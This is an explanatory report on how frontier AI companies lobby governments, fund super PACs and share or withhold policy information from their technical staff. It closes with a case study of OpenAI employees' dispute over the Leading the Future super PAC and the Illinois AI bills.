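# What AI developers tell their own technical staff about lobbying, government deals and policy positions

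## How AI developers try to influence government, and who does the work

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments both regulate these companies and buy from them, so the companies spend money and staff time trying to influence what governments do. Policy activity means anything a company does to influence government or work with it. Its main forms are lobbying, draft legislation, political money, government contracts and public positions.

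### Five kinds of policy activity

Lobbying means contacting lawmakers, their staff or government officials to affect a decision. Organisations that lobby the US federal government must report it every quarter, and most published lobbying figures come from these reports. In the second quarter of 2026, for instance, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. They discussed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company had an urgent reason to lobby because in June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on it, and its models had gone offline.

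A 2007 law and congressional ethics rules effectively ban gifts and kickbacks. Lobbyists mainly provide information, as the newsletter writer cainhillier explains in *Capitol Hill Climbing* (2026). They brief congressional staff, propose changes to technical definitions and sometimes write bill text. They also tell their clients which members of Congress are friendly and which rival companies to guard against.

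The second form is draft legislation. A discussion draft is legislative text that its backers share with lawmakers for comment before anyone introduces a bill. It has no bill number, and the public may never see it. Companies can also propose wording for a bill already under negotiation. Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, alleges in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that Meta privately proposed wording for the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from claims over child safety and privacy.

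Much of the fight over AI bills concerns preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A developer facing many different state laws may want a single national rule, or may want the state laws removed with little to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate dropped a provision that would have effectively barred states from regulating AI. OpenAI and Google had pushed for it and Anthropic had opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

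An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, may take up to $5,000 a year from each person and give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, but it may not give to them or coordinate with them, and it must name its donors. Two 2010 court decisions, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org*, made super PACs possible. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the US tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and campaign within limits and generally need not name its donors publicly. Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups often work together. If a company gives to the nonprofit and the nonprofit gives to the super PAC, the super PAC's filings name the nonprofit, not the company.

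In 2025 Meta openly pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two super PACs, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project (Issue One, 2025). Executives also give in their own names. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies and wealthy individuals behind the industry at more than $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections, counting both super PACs and groups that hide their donors.

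Some AI developers sell to the government as well as lobby it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company offered two of its products to all three branches of the federal government for $1. The $1 offer makes more sense as a way to get officials used to the products than as a sale. Contracts and lobbying also overlap, since Anthropic's lobbying filings for the second quarter of 2026 list Defense Department procurement among their subjects.

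Public positions are the form of influence that anyone can read. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI published a paper on industrial policy that compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and proposed measures such as tax reform and a four-day working week. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* was sceptical of such papers, arguing that companies can propose sweeping ideas they know won't be adopted and still claim that they warned Washington. If that is right, a published position is weak evidence of where a company puts its effort.

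### The people who do it

Many in-house lobbyists come from politics. Anthropic's first was Rachel Appleton, a former Democratic counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee. The company also employed Mary Croghan, a former senior Republican committee staffer. The outside firms it hired also have ties to both parties. According to the Washington Examiner, Republican lobbyists founded Continental Strategy, while Tower 19 leans Democratic.

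Outside lobbying firms usually have many clients. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working in the second quarter of 2026 for six companies: Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Of these, 31 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six. A lobbyist whose firm also represents a competitor may know more about a developer's plans in Congress than the developer's own engineers do, although nobody has measured this.

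A company's policy team, also called global affairs or public policy, forms the company's positions and argues for them. In the spring of 2026, Chris Lehane, a longtime political operative, was OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Sarah Heck, who had worked at the payments company Stripe and on the National Security Council under President Obama, headed public policy at Anthropic. Chief executives also do some of the persuading, and a few have formal roles. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, was appointed to a White House advisory council on AI in 2026.

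Organisations outside the company also do some of the work. Trade associations lobby for many members at once, so a company can back a position without putting its name to it. TechNet and NetChoice, two of the main technology associations, spent $440,000 and $60,000 respectively on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups are also legally separate from developers, even where a developer or its executives supply much of the money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has donated to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation, while Anthropic has funded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that supports regulation.

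### How much developers spend on lobbying

In the latest filings, which cover July to September 2026, Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying, more than any other Big Tech firm, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

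Figures for individual companies go up to the second quarter. Lobbying spending by the two specialist developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, has grown only recently. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). A year later, both spent far more.

| Federal lobbying, $ million | Q1 2026, Axios | Q2 2026, Axios | Q2 2026, Issue One |
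|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | nearly 6 |
| Google / Alphabet | 2.9 | 3.57 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | – | 2.69 | about 3 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | nearly 2 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The totals vary by source, most obviously for Google. POGO must also count more broadly than Issue One, because Issue One's second-quarter figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to $4.4 million, while POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the same companies and months. The two series therefore can't be reliably combined, though both show increases.

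AI has also become a large part of the lobbying trade. More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, according to a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, summarised in Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

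These federal figures exclude lobbying in the states, where much AI law originates. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Lehane told Axios that OpenAI was promoting its economic proposals in the states because they had a better chance there.

### What the lobbying figures miss

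Lobbying reports cover people who contact officials. Most members of a policy team rarely do, so they do not appear in the reports, no matter how much they shape what the lobbyists ask for. Stanford researchers Hall and Sun (2026) tried to count these employees across American business in *Investing in Political Expertise*.

Hall and Sun began with the public LinkedIn histories of roughly 100 million workers and searched the job titles for terms such as "public affair" and "legislative affair". This gave about 1.56 million positions that might be policy jobs. Titles can mislead, since a "government contract manager" does no policy work in their sense, so they turned to job listings, which describe duties. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to classify some 46,600 listings as policy jobs or not. It classified 94% of those with "government affairs" in the title as policy jobs, but only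 43% of those in the broad "policy" category. When the researchers classified 500 listings by hand, their labels matched GPT-4's on 95.8% of them. As a further test, they checked which words set policy jobs apart in a random sample of 103,354 listings; "regulatory", "government" and "legislative" were among the strongest.

A statistical model then used GPT-4's classifications, along with the year and each company's industry and size, to estimate the probability that each LinkedIn position was a policy job. The probabilities add up to 258,722 policy staff, or about 167,000 without those who handle regulatory compliance. Federal disclosures for the same companies listed 12,923 lobbyists. The paper's main estimate, that policy teams are "very roughly" 13 times larger than lobbying teams, excludes compliance staff, and including them raises the ratio to 20 to 1.

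The ratio of policy staff to lobbyists is much smaller at the largest companies. The average Fortune 100 company had about 52 policy staff and 18 lobbyists. Meta had about 126 and 64, and Amazon 77 and 43, both closer to two to one. Hall and Sun do not single out OpenAI or Anthropic, and their LinkedIn data cover people who joined the site between 2016 and 2023, before either company had much of a presence in Washington. Applying any of these ratios to the specialist AI developers would be guesswork. Hall and Sun also could not observe how policy staff spend their time, and someone with a policy title may spend half the week on other work.

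Even at two to one, much political work goes on outside the filings. Policy staff write position papers, commission polls and studies, and build relationships with outside groups, and lobbyists then use the results. The two groups seem to be distinct, since nearly 70% of lobbyists had worked in government, against less than 2% of policy staff. Hall and Sun told GPT-4 to leave out jobs that deal only with government sales or contracts, so an employee who negotiates with the Pentagon may appear neither in their headcount nor in a lobbying report.

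Policy teams also do work inside the company. Hall and Sun quote a Netflix listing in which the new hire is expected to "explain the impact of public policy developments on the business". But the colleagues mentioned in such listings are mostly in business, product, legal and communications roles, and only 2.6% of the policy listings were mainly about advising product teams.

### Why technical staff have a stake

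Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build, test and study AI models, including those who work on safety. Many of them joined their company because of what it promised about safety. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that aimed to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company around safety research. Someone who took a job for that reason has reason to care whether the company's lobbyists are asking for stricter or weaker rules. It is not obvious from outside the company which they are asking for, as the split over state AI laws in 2025 suggests.

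Technical staff also influence governments through their research, which companies cite when they argue about how to test models or how much to disclose. The research gives these arguments a technical authority that a lobbyist alone would lack. Anthropic, for example, has called for more government evaluation of AI systems, and its case draws on what researchers have learned by evaluating them. A company can use a safety researcher's findings to support a policy position that the researcher has never read and might not agree with.

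How much do technical staff know about their employer's policy activity, and how do they find out? What do companies withhold from them, and why? Does the information gap between technical staff and their company's executives and policy teams stop safety researchers from judging whether their work serves its stated purpose?

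## How policy information reaches technical staff, and where it stops

A policy position typically passes through four steps, though companies sometimes skip steps or take them out of order. A few people form the position, and then lobbyists and executives argue for it privately with officials. The company may then announce it, and someone may explain it to staff. No AI developer is known to have published a full record of one position's path, so this sequence is inferred from executives' statements, leaks and former employees' accounts.

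### From a few people to the whole company

Members of the policy team, company lawyers and one or two executives usually learn about a position first. Sometimes the chief executive drafts it. Dario Amodei has written that he sketched several alternative versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models, and discussed them with the bill's sponsor. He then worked with Anthropic's lawyers to turn one version into formal text, and wrote most of the company's letter proposing amendments, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report. Policy staff may also ask a researcher a technical question, such as whether a proposed test is practical, but the researcher can answer it without learning what the company plans to ask for.

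A few prominent researchers have more influence than most technical staff. Some say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, as Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi describes a "small cadre" of elite scientists, so their access is weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer knows.

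Once lobbying begins, the officials and congressional aides who meet the company's lobbyists also learn what it wants, and may also see the exact wording of a bill it has drafted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the company shared its draft of a federal AI bill with "a small number of congressional offices".

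The company then decides whether to announce its position, unless a leak makes it public first. Politico published Anthropic's draft in October 2026, as Hashim noted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). OpenAI set itself a demanding standard for this step in June 2026, when it wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that AI companies have a responsibility to be clear about their policy positions and "how we're advocating for them". A company can state its positions in a blog post, but to be clear about how it advocates for them, it would have to describe its meetings, spending and proposed wording.

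AI developers often explain policy decisions to their staff only after announcing them. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote an internal memo about an agreement with the Pentagon that the company had already announced. OpenAI was renegotiating the agreement to add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans. Nolan reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026) that the memo also appeared on social media, where the public could read the same explanation as the staff.

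### Internal channels

Much of a developer's internal communication happens in chat threads. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, said that everything there ran on Slack, a workplace chat service, and that he received about ten emails in his time at the company, according to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*. In a chat thread, an engineer can question the policy team in front of colleagues, who can see whether anyone answers. Threads work better for short questions and objections than for long documents. People also miss threads, and French-Owen found Slack "incredibly distracting" for anyone who did not organise their channels.

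Some of OpenAI's Slack workspaces required permission to enter, and the company guarded its revenue and spending figures closely. Restricted channels can be used to share material too sensitive for open ones, such as draft bill text or notes from a meeting with a senator. French-Owen's account, as reported by Windows Central, does not cover where OpenAI kept its lobbying plans, though a restricted channel would be a likely place.

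Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he speaks to all of Anthropic for an hour every two weeks. He works from a three- or four-page document, covers three or four topics, such as models, products, the rest of the industry and geopolitics, and then takes questions. He also answers questions in his own Slack channel and writes about concerns that come up in internal surveys. He said he can be "entirely unfiltered" with staff he trusts.

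That is a chief executive's description of his own candour, and it does not establish how much he tells staff about lobbying. An hour on several subjects leaves little time to discuss the wording of a bill. Staff can ask questions, although some may hesitate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, compared Amodei's approach with the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, and noted that critics think a culture of unrestrained candour can make employees less open.

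Memos are better for setting out a full argument, because staff can read them closely and return to them later. They are also easy to copy, so an executive who expects a leak will write for outside readers as well. A preview of a public post is safer for the company, since the text is about to be published anyway. It also gives staff a chance to spot mistakes or object, if it arrives early enough for someone to change the post.

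Staff also rely on the press and on each other. French-Owen said the media regularly broke OpenAI news before the company announced it internally. A former Anthropic researcher, asked in an online discussion about the company's policy work, recalled hearing bits of gossip about it but was not confident of understanding any of it.

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. The estimate is a judgement, based mainly on model capabilities, training methods and safety work. The share could well be lower for lobbying, because technical staff produce much of the technical information themselves, while the policy team produces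 the information about lobbying.

### Four forms of the information gap

In the simplest case, nobody tells the technical staff. Suppose a company's lobbyist asks a senator's office to delete a clause requiring outside audits of AI models. The office deletes it, and nobody tells anyone outside the policy team about the request. A company engineer who builds auditing tools sees only that the final bill has no audit requirement.

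Companies may tell staff about a decision late, often after the press has reported it. For example, a newspaper might report in the morning that a company has agreed to supply a government agency, and the chief executive might post an explanation to staff that afternoon. By then the company has signed the contract, so employees can still object, but they can't influence the terms unless the deal is reopened.

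A third form is harder to notice because staff hear the position but not the actions or text behind it. For example, the head of policy might say at a company meeting that the company supports mandatory federal safety tests, and the safety researchers might applaud. But the bill its lobbyists are circulating would cancel stricter state laws as well as create those tests. The statement is true, but it leaves the researchers with a mistaken idea of what the company is lobbying for.

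Finally, the company's leaders may not know exactly what it is lobbying for. For example, a chief executive might approve a one-page list of goals, which two policy staff and an outside law firm turn into 40 pages of bill text. If an engineer then asks whether the company wants to override state laws, the chief executive might say no in good faith, unaware that the bill text would do so.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in December 2026 that he had not read the federal bill text that his team shared with Congress, and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He explained that the text was not part of a major push to pass a bill, and that in a real push he would read every word twice, as 凤凰网 reported. That may be a sensible way for a busy executive to divide his time, but even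 an executive who answers frankly at a company meeting can't tell staff what is in text he hasn't read.

Outsiders often have trouble telling these forms apart. If a news story surprises an engineer, the company may have told staff nothing, or the engineer may have missed a post in a busy channel or heard the position at a meeting without the detail that made the news. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Earlier memos would help staff who hear late, but they wouldn't help if the chief executive hasn't read the bill.

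### Reasons for withholding

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some policy activity confidential. For example, a company that asks for one clause but would settle for a weaker one loses bargaining power if the other side finds out. This justifies hiding its priorities and fallback positions from officials, rivals and opponents until the negotiation ends, but from staff only to the extent that they might pass them on. It is a much weaker reason to hide text the company has already given to Congress, although rival lobbyists may not have seen it.

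A related argument comes from online discussions about AI safety. Suppose a company expects the EU's AI Act to pass and thinks some of its provisions create work without making anyone safer. The company might fairly say in public that it supports the Act's goals while trying in private to remove those provisions. This is technically lobbying to weaken the law, but a company can favour a bill without liking every clause.

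The argument is sound if the provisions really are flaws. Safety researchers are often well placed to judge whether a testing or reporting rule would reduce risk, but they can't judge wording they haven't seen. The argument can therefore excuse some private negotiation, but it gives the company no reason to keep the proposed changes from its own researchers and, if anything, is a reason to consult them.

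Leaks are a more practical worry. In March 2026 Amodei apologised for the tone of an internal message criticising President Trump, which had leaked and jeopardised Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company that has had this experience will hesitate to send 2,500 people its view of a live negotiation. Curi reported that OpenAI fired three employees around the start of October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, but did not link that information to policy.

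The risk of leaks justifies limiting who sees live details until they become public. But a leaked list of the changes a company has requested in a bill would probably do less damage than an executive's frank opinion of the president. Amodei apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. A company can therefore tell staff a good deal about its requests without putting its executives' private opinions in writing.

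In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A company that circulates its lawyers' advice widely may lose that protection, so it has good reason to restrict the advice to people who need it for their jobs, possibly indefinitely. The Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo on whether a bill would expose the company to lawsuits is normally privileged, but a letter asking a legislator to change the bill is not, because the company has sent it to an outsider.

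A company has little choice about who sees the details of classified work. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see them until the government declassifies them. The company can often still tell other staff that a contract exists and which uses company policy forbids, although the government sometimes classifies even the contract's existence.

Securities rules can limit what a company tells its staff when the news could move its share price. Employees may not trade on important information that the public lacks, so a listed company such as Microsoft might confine news of a large government contract to a small group until it announces the deal. It could also tell more people and bar them from trading until then. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has another reason for caution, because the law limits what it may say publicly around the sale and a staff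 memo can leak. But few requests to amend a bill would affect a share price, so securities rules are seldom a good reason to keep such requests from staff.

Some technical staff aren't interested in policy, or feel that it is too complicated for them to judge. That is a reason not to send everyone every document, but it doesn't justify refusing an employee who asks. Critics of Anthropic have argued that researchers who leave policy to the experts would not notice if the company began to work against its stated aims.

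Some employees do take an interest in their company's government deals and lobbying. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, a Defense Department computer vision project. In May 2026 OpenAI employees pressed their policy chief about the super PAC Leading the Future, according to one of them who spoke to Transformer for *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

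Companies may also keep staff uninformed because staff might object, a reason they would be reluctant to give. This is an inference, but the incentive is clear. According to Curi, researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and a source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. Policymakers complained to Axios about companies that oppose a proposal and later support it. An executive could reasonably argue that governments need a negotiating partner whose position doesn't change from week to week. That would justify settling disagreements before talks begin, but not keeping staff uninformed to prevent disagreement.

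### Survey evidence

No known survey has measured what employees of AI companies know about their employer's policy activity. Nobody can say what share of engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic could name a bill their company had lobbied on, or whether safety researchers know more than other engineers.

The closest current effort is an anonymous survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, which developed the questions with Coventry University. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The listed topics include awareness of concerns that an employee could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure, but not lobbying. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies, and respondents don't have to name their employer.

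Adding questions about lobbying to that survey would not fully solve the problem. People who choose to answer a survey about raising concerns may differ from their colleagues. AIWI is also building a coalition against preemption in AI law, so some employees might doubt its neutrality on questions about their company's lobbying.

Other sources help even less. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of machine learning researchers, but it dates from 2021, before the recent growth in AI lobbying. Anthropic's internal surveys might be relevant, since Amodei says they reveal what worries staff, but they would help only if the company published the results. Buck and Anders asked some AI company staff how useful their inside information was for making AI safe, a much broader subject than lobbying, and wished that someone would do a proper survey.

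Without a survey, the evidence comes mostly from leaks, interviews and public disputes. These overrepresent failures, because reporters are more likely to write about staff learning of a contract from the news than about a policy team briefing engineers well. They also miss some failures, because staff can't dispute an action they never discover.

A useful survey would ask about facts that researchers can check. It could name a bill and ask employees what position their company took, what changes it requested, and when and how they found out. If it asked only whether they felt well informed, someone who had heard the position but hadn't read the text behind it might well say yes.

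## OpenAI staff and the super PAC Leading the Future

The best-documented dispute between an AI developer's technical staff and its leaders over political activity took place at OpenAI in 2026. It concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund. The donations appear in federal filings, several employees commented under their own names, and reporters obtained some of the Slack messages in which executives answered staff. The employees mainly wanted to know whether the super PAC's campaign was Brockman's private business or part of OpenAI's policy activity.

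### How the group began

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, chiefly from Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to support friendly candidates from both parties in the 2026 midterms and oppose politicians it saw as holding the AI industry back, according to Fortune (2025). Piper (2026) noted in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the group's press release described "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". Readers could reasonably conclude from that phrase that companies backed the group, not only wealthy individuals.

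The group said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Each had given $12.5 million by the end of June 2026, according to federal filings cited in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group.

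Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Wired that he had helped set up Leading the Future but was not involved in running it and had given it no feedback since the launch. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that Lehane, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies.

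Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said that Lehane had earlier effectively created Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Josh Vlasto was Fairshake's main spokesman and now runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffat. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto for the job, and that neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied it when asked. The lack of a denial is weak evidence that he did, although they could easily have denied the story if it were false.

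### The February memo and the May meeting

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to the pro-regulation group Public First Action. The same week, Lehane told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would not make similar donations but that employees could support whomever they liked. Hadas Gold reported for CNN in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending. That is a sensible reason, since a company that pays an outside group lets others decide which candidates to attack and what the advertisements say.

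One version of CNN's story adds that the memo acknowledged that Brockman and several of OpenAI's large investors had donated to Leading the Future. If so, staff had an official account of the donations six months after the launch. Lehane also told Wired that OpenAI had repeatedly said, including in internal posts to employees, that it did not directly fund any super PAC.

In February, Brockman told Wired that his political donations, which also included $25 million to a super PAC supporting President Trump, served OpenAI's founding mission. This made it harder to separate the donations from the company. Employees who had heard that the money was personal had good reason to ask for a clearer answer.

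OpenAI employees criticised the donation to Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Brockman told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the ways the group had used its money.

Wired reported in May that a marketing agency working for Build American AI, part of the Leading the Future network, was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future said it had dropped a vendor that had used the service without its knowledge.

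The anonymous employee who told Transformer about the May meeting with Lehane described it as tense. Staff wanted OpenAI to explain its relationship with the super PAC, and in the same weeks they raised concerns about some of the company's own policy actions. The description of the meeting as tense comes from that one person, but there is much stronger evidence that staff were worried, because OpenAI soon answered them in public.

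### The June 1 statement

Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that on June 1 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post about the company's political advocacy for employees. OpenAI published the post the same day. The company wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, had no employee-funded PAC, and would be open about any change. It also said that Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal and that the company neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations".

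The post also included a sentence that employees could quote to outsiders: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another technical employee, said staff could now show the post to congressional aides.

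An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon called it a mistake to equate Leading the Future with the company's global affairs team, and said the two had opposite views on certain issues. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that people there regarded the super PAC as the real voice of OpenAI. He said congressional offices routinely attributed its wishes to the company because the company's executives supplied the money. Both could be right, because lawmakers can assume that a super PAC speaks for a company even when it disagrees with the company's lobbyists.

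On June 11, ten days after the statement, Transformer published an article on what OpenAI had left out. The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the network, or suggest that anyone inside the network might regard OpenAI as a funder. Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, had told Transformer in a text message on May 3 that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later how Lehane and the group's leaders divided the work, Leamer wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffat and Vlasto.

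OpenAI and the super PAC denied it. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the super PAC's decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. She said that Lehane had been consulted when the super PAC was starting up but had no current role.

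Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. He also wrote that Leading the Future funds his organisation, Build American AI. The super PAC's filings name the Brockmans as donors, so their money could have reached Build American AI even if they never gave to it directly. Build American AI need not disclose its donors, so public filings can't establish who pays for it. Leamer's messages are good evidence of how one senior person in the network saw the arrangement, but they do little to establish that OpenAI paid for it.

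The omission of Lehane's role is better established, since Lehane had confirmed the role himself. OpenAI's denial says, in the present tense, that it does not direct the group, which can be true even though its policy chief helped create the group a year earlier. But an employee deciding whether the super PAC had anything to do with OpenAI would probably want to know about Lehane's role as well as the denial.

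OpenAI also wrote in the post that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors had been running anonymous accounts on X. Obsolete reported that two of these accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", posed as opponents in the debate over AI. Staff whom the statement had reassured now had a new reason to ask what Brockman's money was funding.

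### What Brockman told staff

Employees answered Kwon's preview on Slack. One warned that researchers might leave for Anthropic over the issue, and the message drew 24 "agree" reactions. Kwon replied in the thread. Executives could see from the reactions that the writer was not alone, though 24 were too few to show what most of the company thought. Losing researchers to Anthropic would also matter commercially, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and Anthropic is OpenAI's closest rival.

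After the Transformer article appeared on June 11, Brockman himself addressed staff on Slack. He said he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he had been thinking hard about how to "turn the ship" on it. He also said the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time", which left open the possibility of later donations.

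Brockman did not announce this publicly, and the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it on September 30. For almost 16 weeks, OpenAI's staff knew something about their president's political spending that voters, candidates and most reporters did not. In mid-July, Fearn was still describing the $25 million as half of a $50 million commitment. The filings showed that the second half had not arrived, but not that Brockman had told his staff it wasn't planned.

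This case bears on the worry about leaks, which companies give as a reason for telling staff little. The message did eventually leak, and Lovely described more of the Slack discussion two days after the Times report. But it stayed out of the news for most of the summer, even though reporters were following the super PAC closely during an election campaign. The leak also seems to have done OpenAI little harm, since the message made Brockman look more responsive to his staff than the public had supposed.

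### The Illinois bills

Staff were also unhappy that OpenAI itself had supported SB 3444, a bill introduced by Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham in February 2026. The bill would have limited AI developers' liability for disasters, such as those involving 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. PPC Land described OpenAI's support as a notable shift from mostly defending itself against restrictive bills to backing one that critics found unusually permissive.

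Anthropic backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans, and made them liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's preferred bill was weak on liability for catastrophes and unlikely to pass.

OpenAI employees expressed disappointment at the company's support for SB 3444. Transformer reported that within weeks the company had dropped the bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger one. SB 315 has since become law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it requires large developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits, starting in 2028 at the earliest, and neither California nor New York has such a requirement.

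The order of events suggests that staff had some influence, but Transformer did not report that their objections caused the change. OpenAI may have given up on SB 3444 because it expected the bill to fail. It may also have preferred to support a strong law that was likely to pass rather than be seen opposing it. Lehane was already promoting what he calls "reverse federalism", in which state laws such as SB 315 become the model for a national one. By September, he was telling reporters that OpenAI backed two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits.

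The super PAC's network moved in a similar direction. In 2025 it spent $10 million on a campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. On May 28, 2026, Build American AI said it supported an Illinois AI safety bill but criticised its third-party audit requirement, fearing the audits could become politicised, according to Gizmodo. On the same day Brockman publicly denied that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future. The super PAC also endorsed New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety and reporting, after spending millions against one of the act's authors.

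OpenAI and the group were reacting to the same events, so their parallel shifts do not prove that OpenAI was steering it. The group's continued spending on candidates who oppose strict regulation suggests that OpenAI was not. Andreessen Horowitz had also given the group twice as much as the Brockmans had. The parallel shifts do help to explain why congressional offices found the two organisations hard to tell apart.

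### Employees' donations to the other side

Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance supports candidates who favour tighter AI safety rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000, and three researchers, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave $5,000 each.

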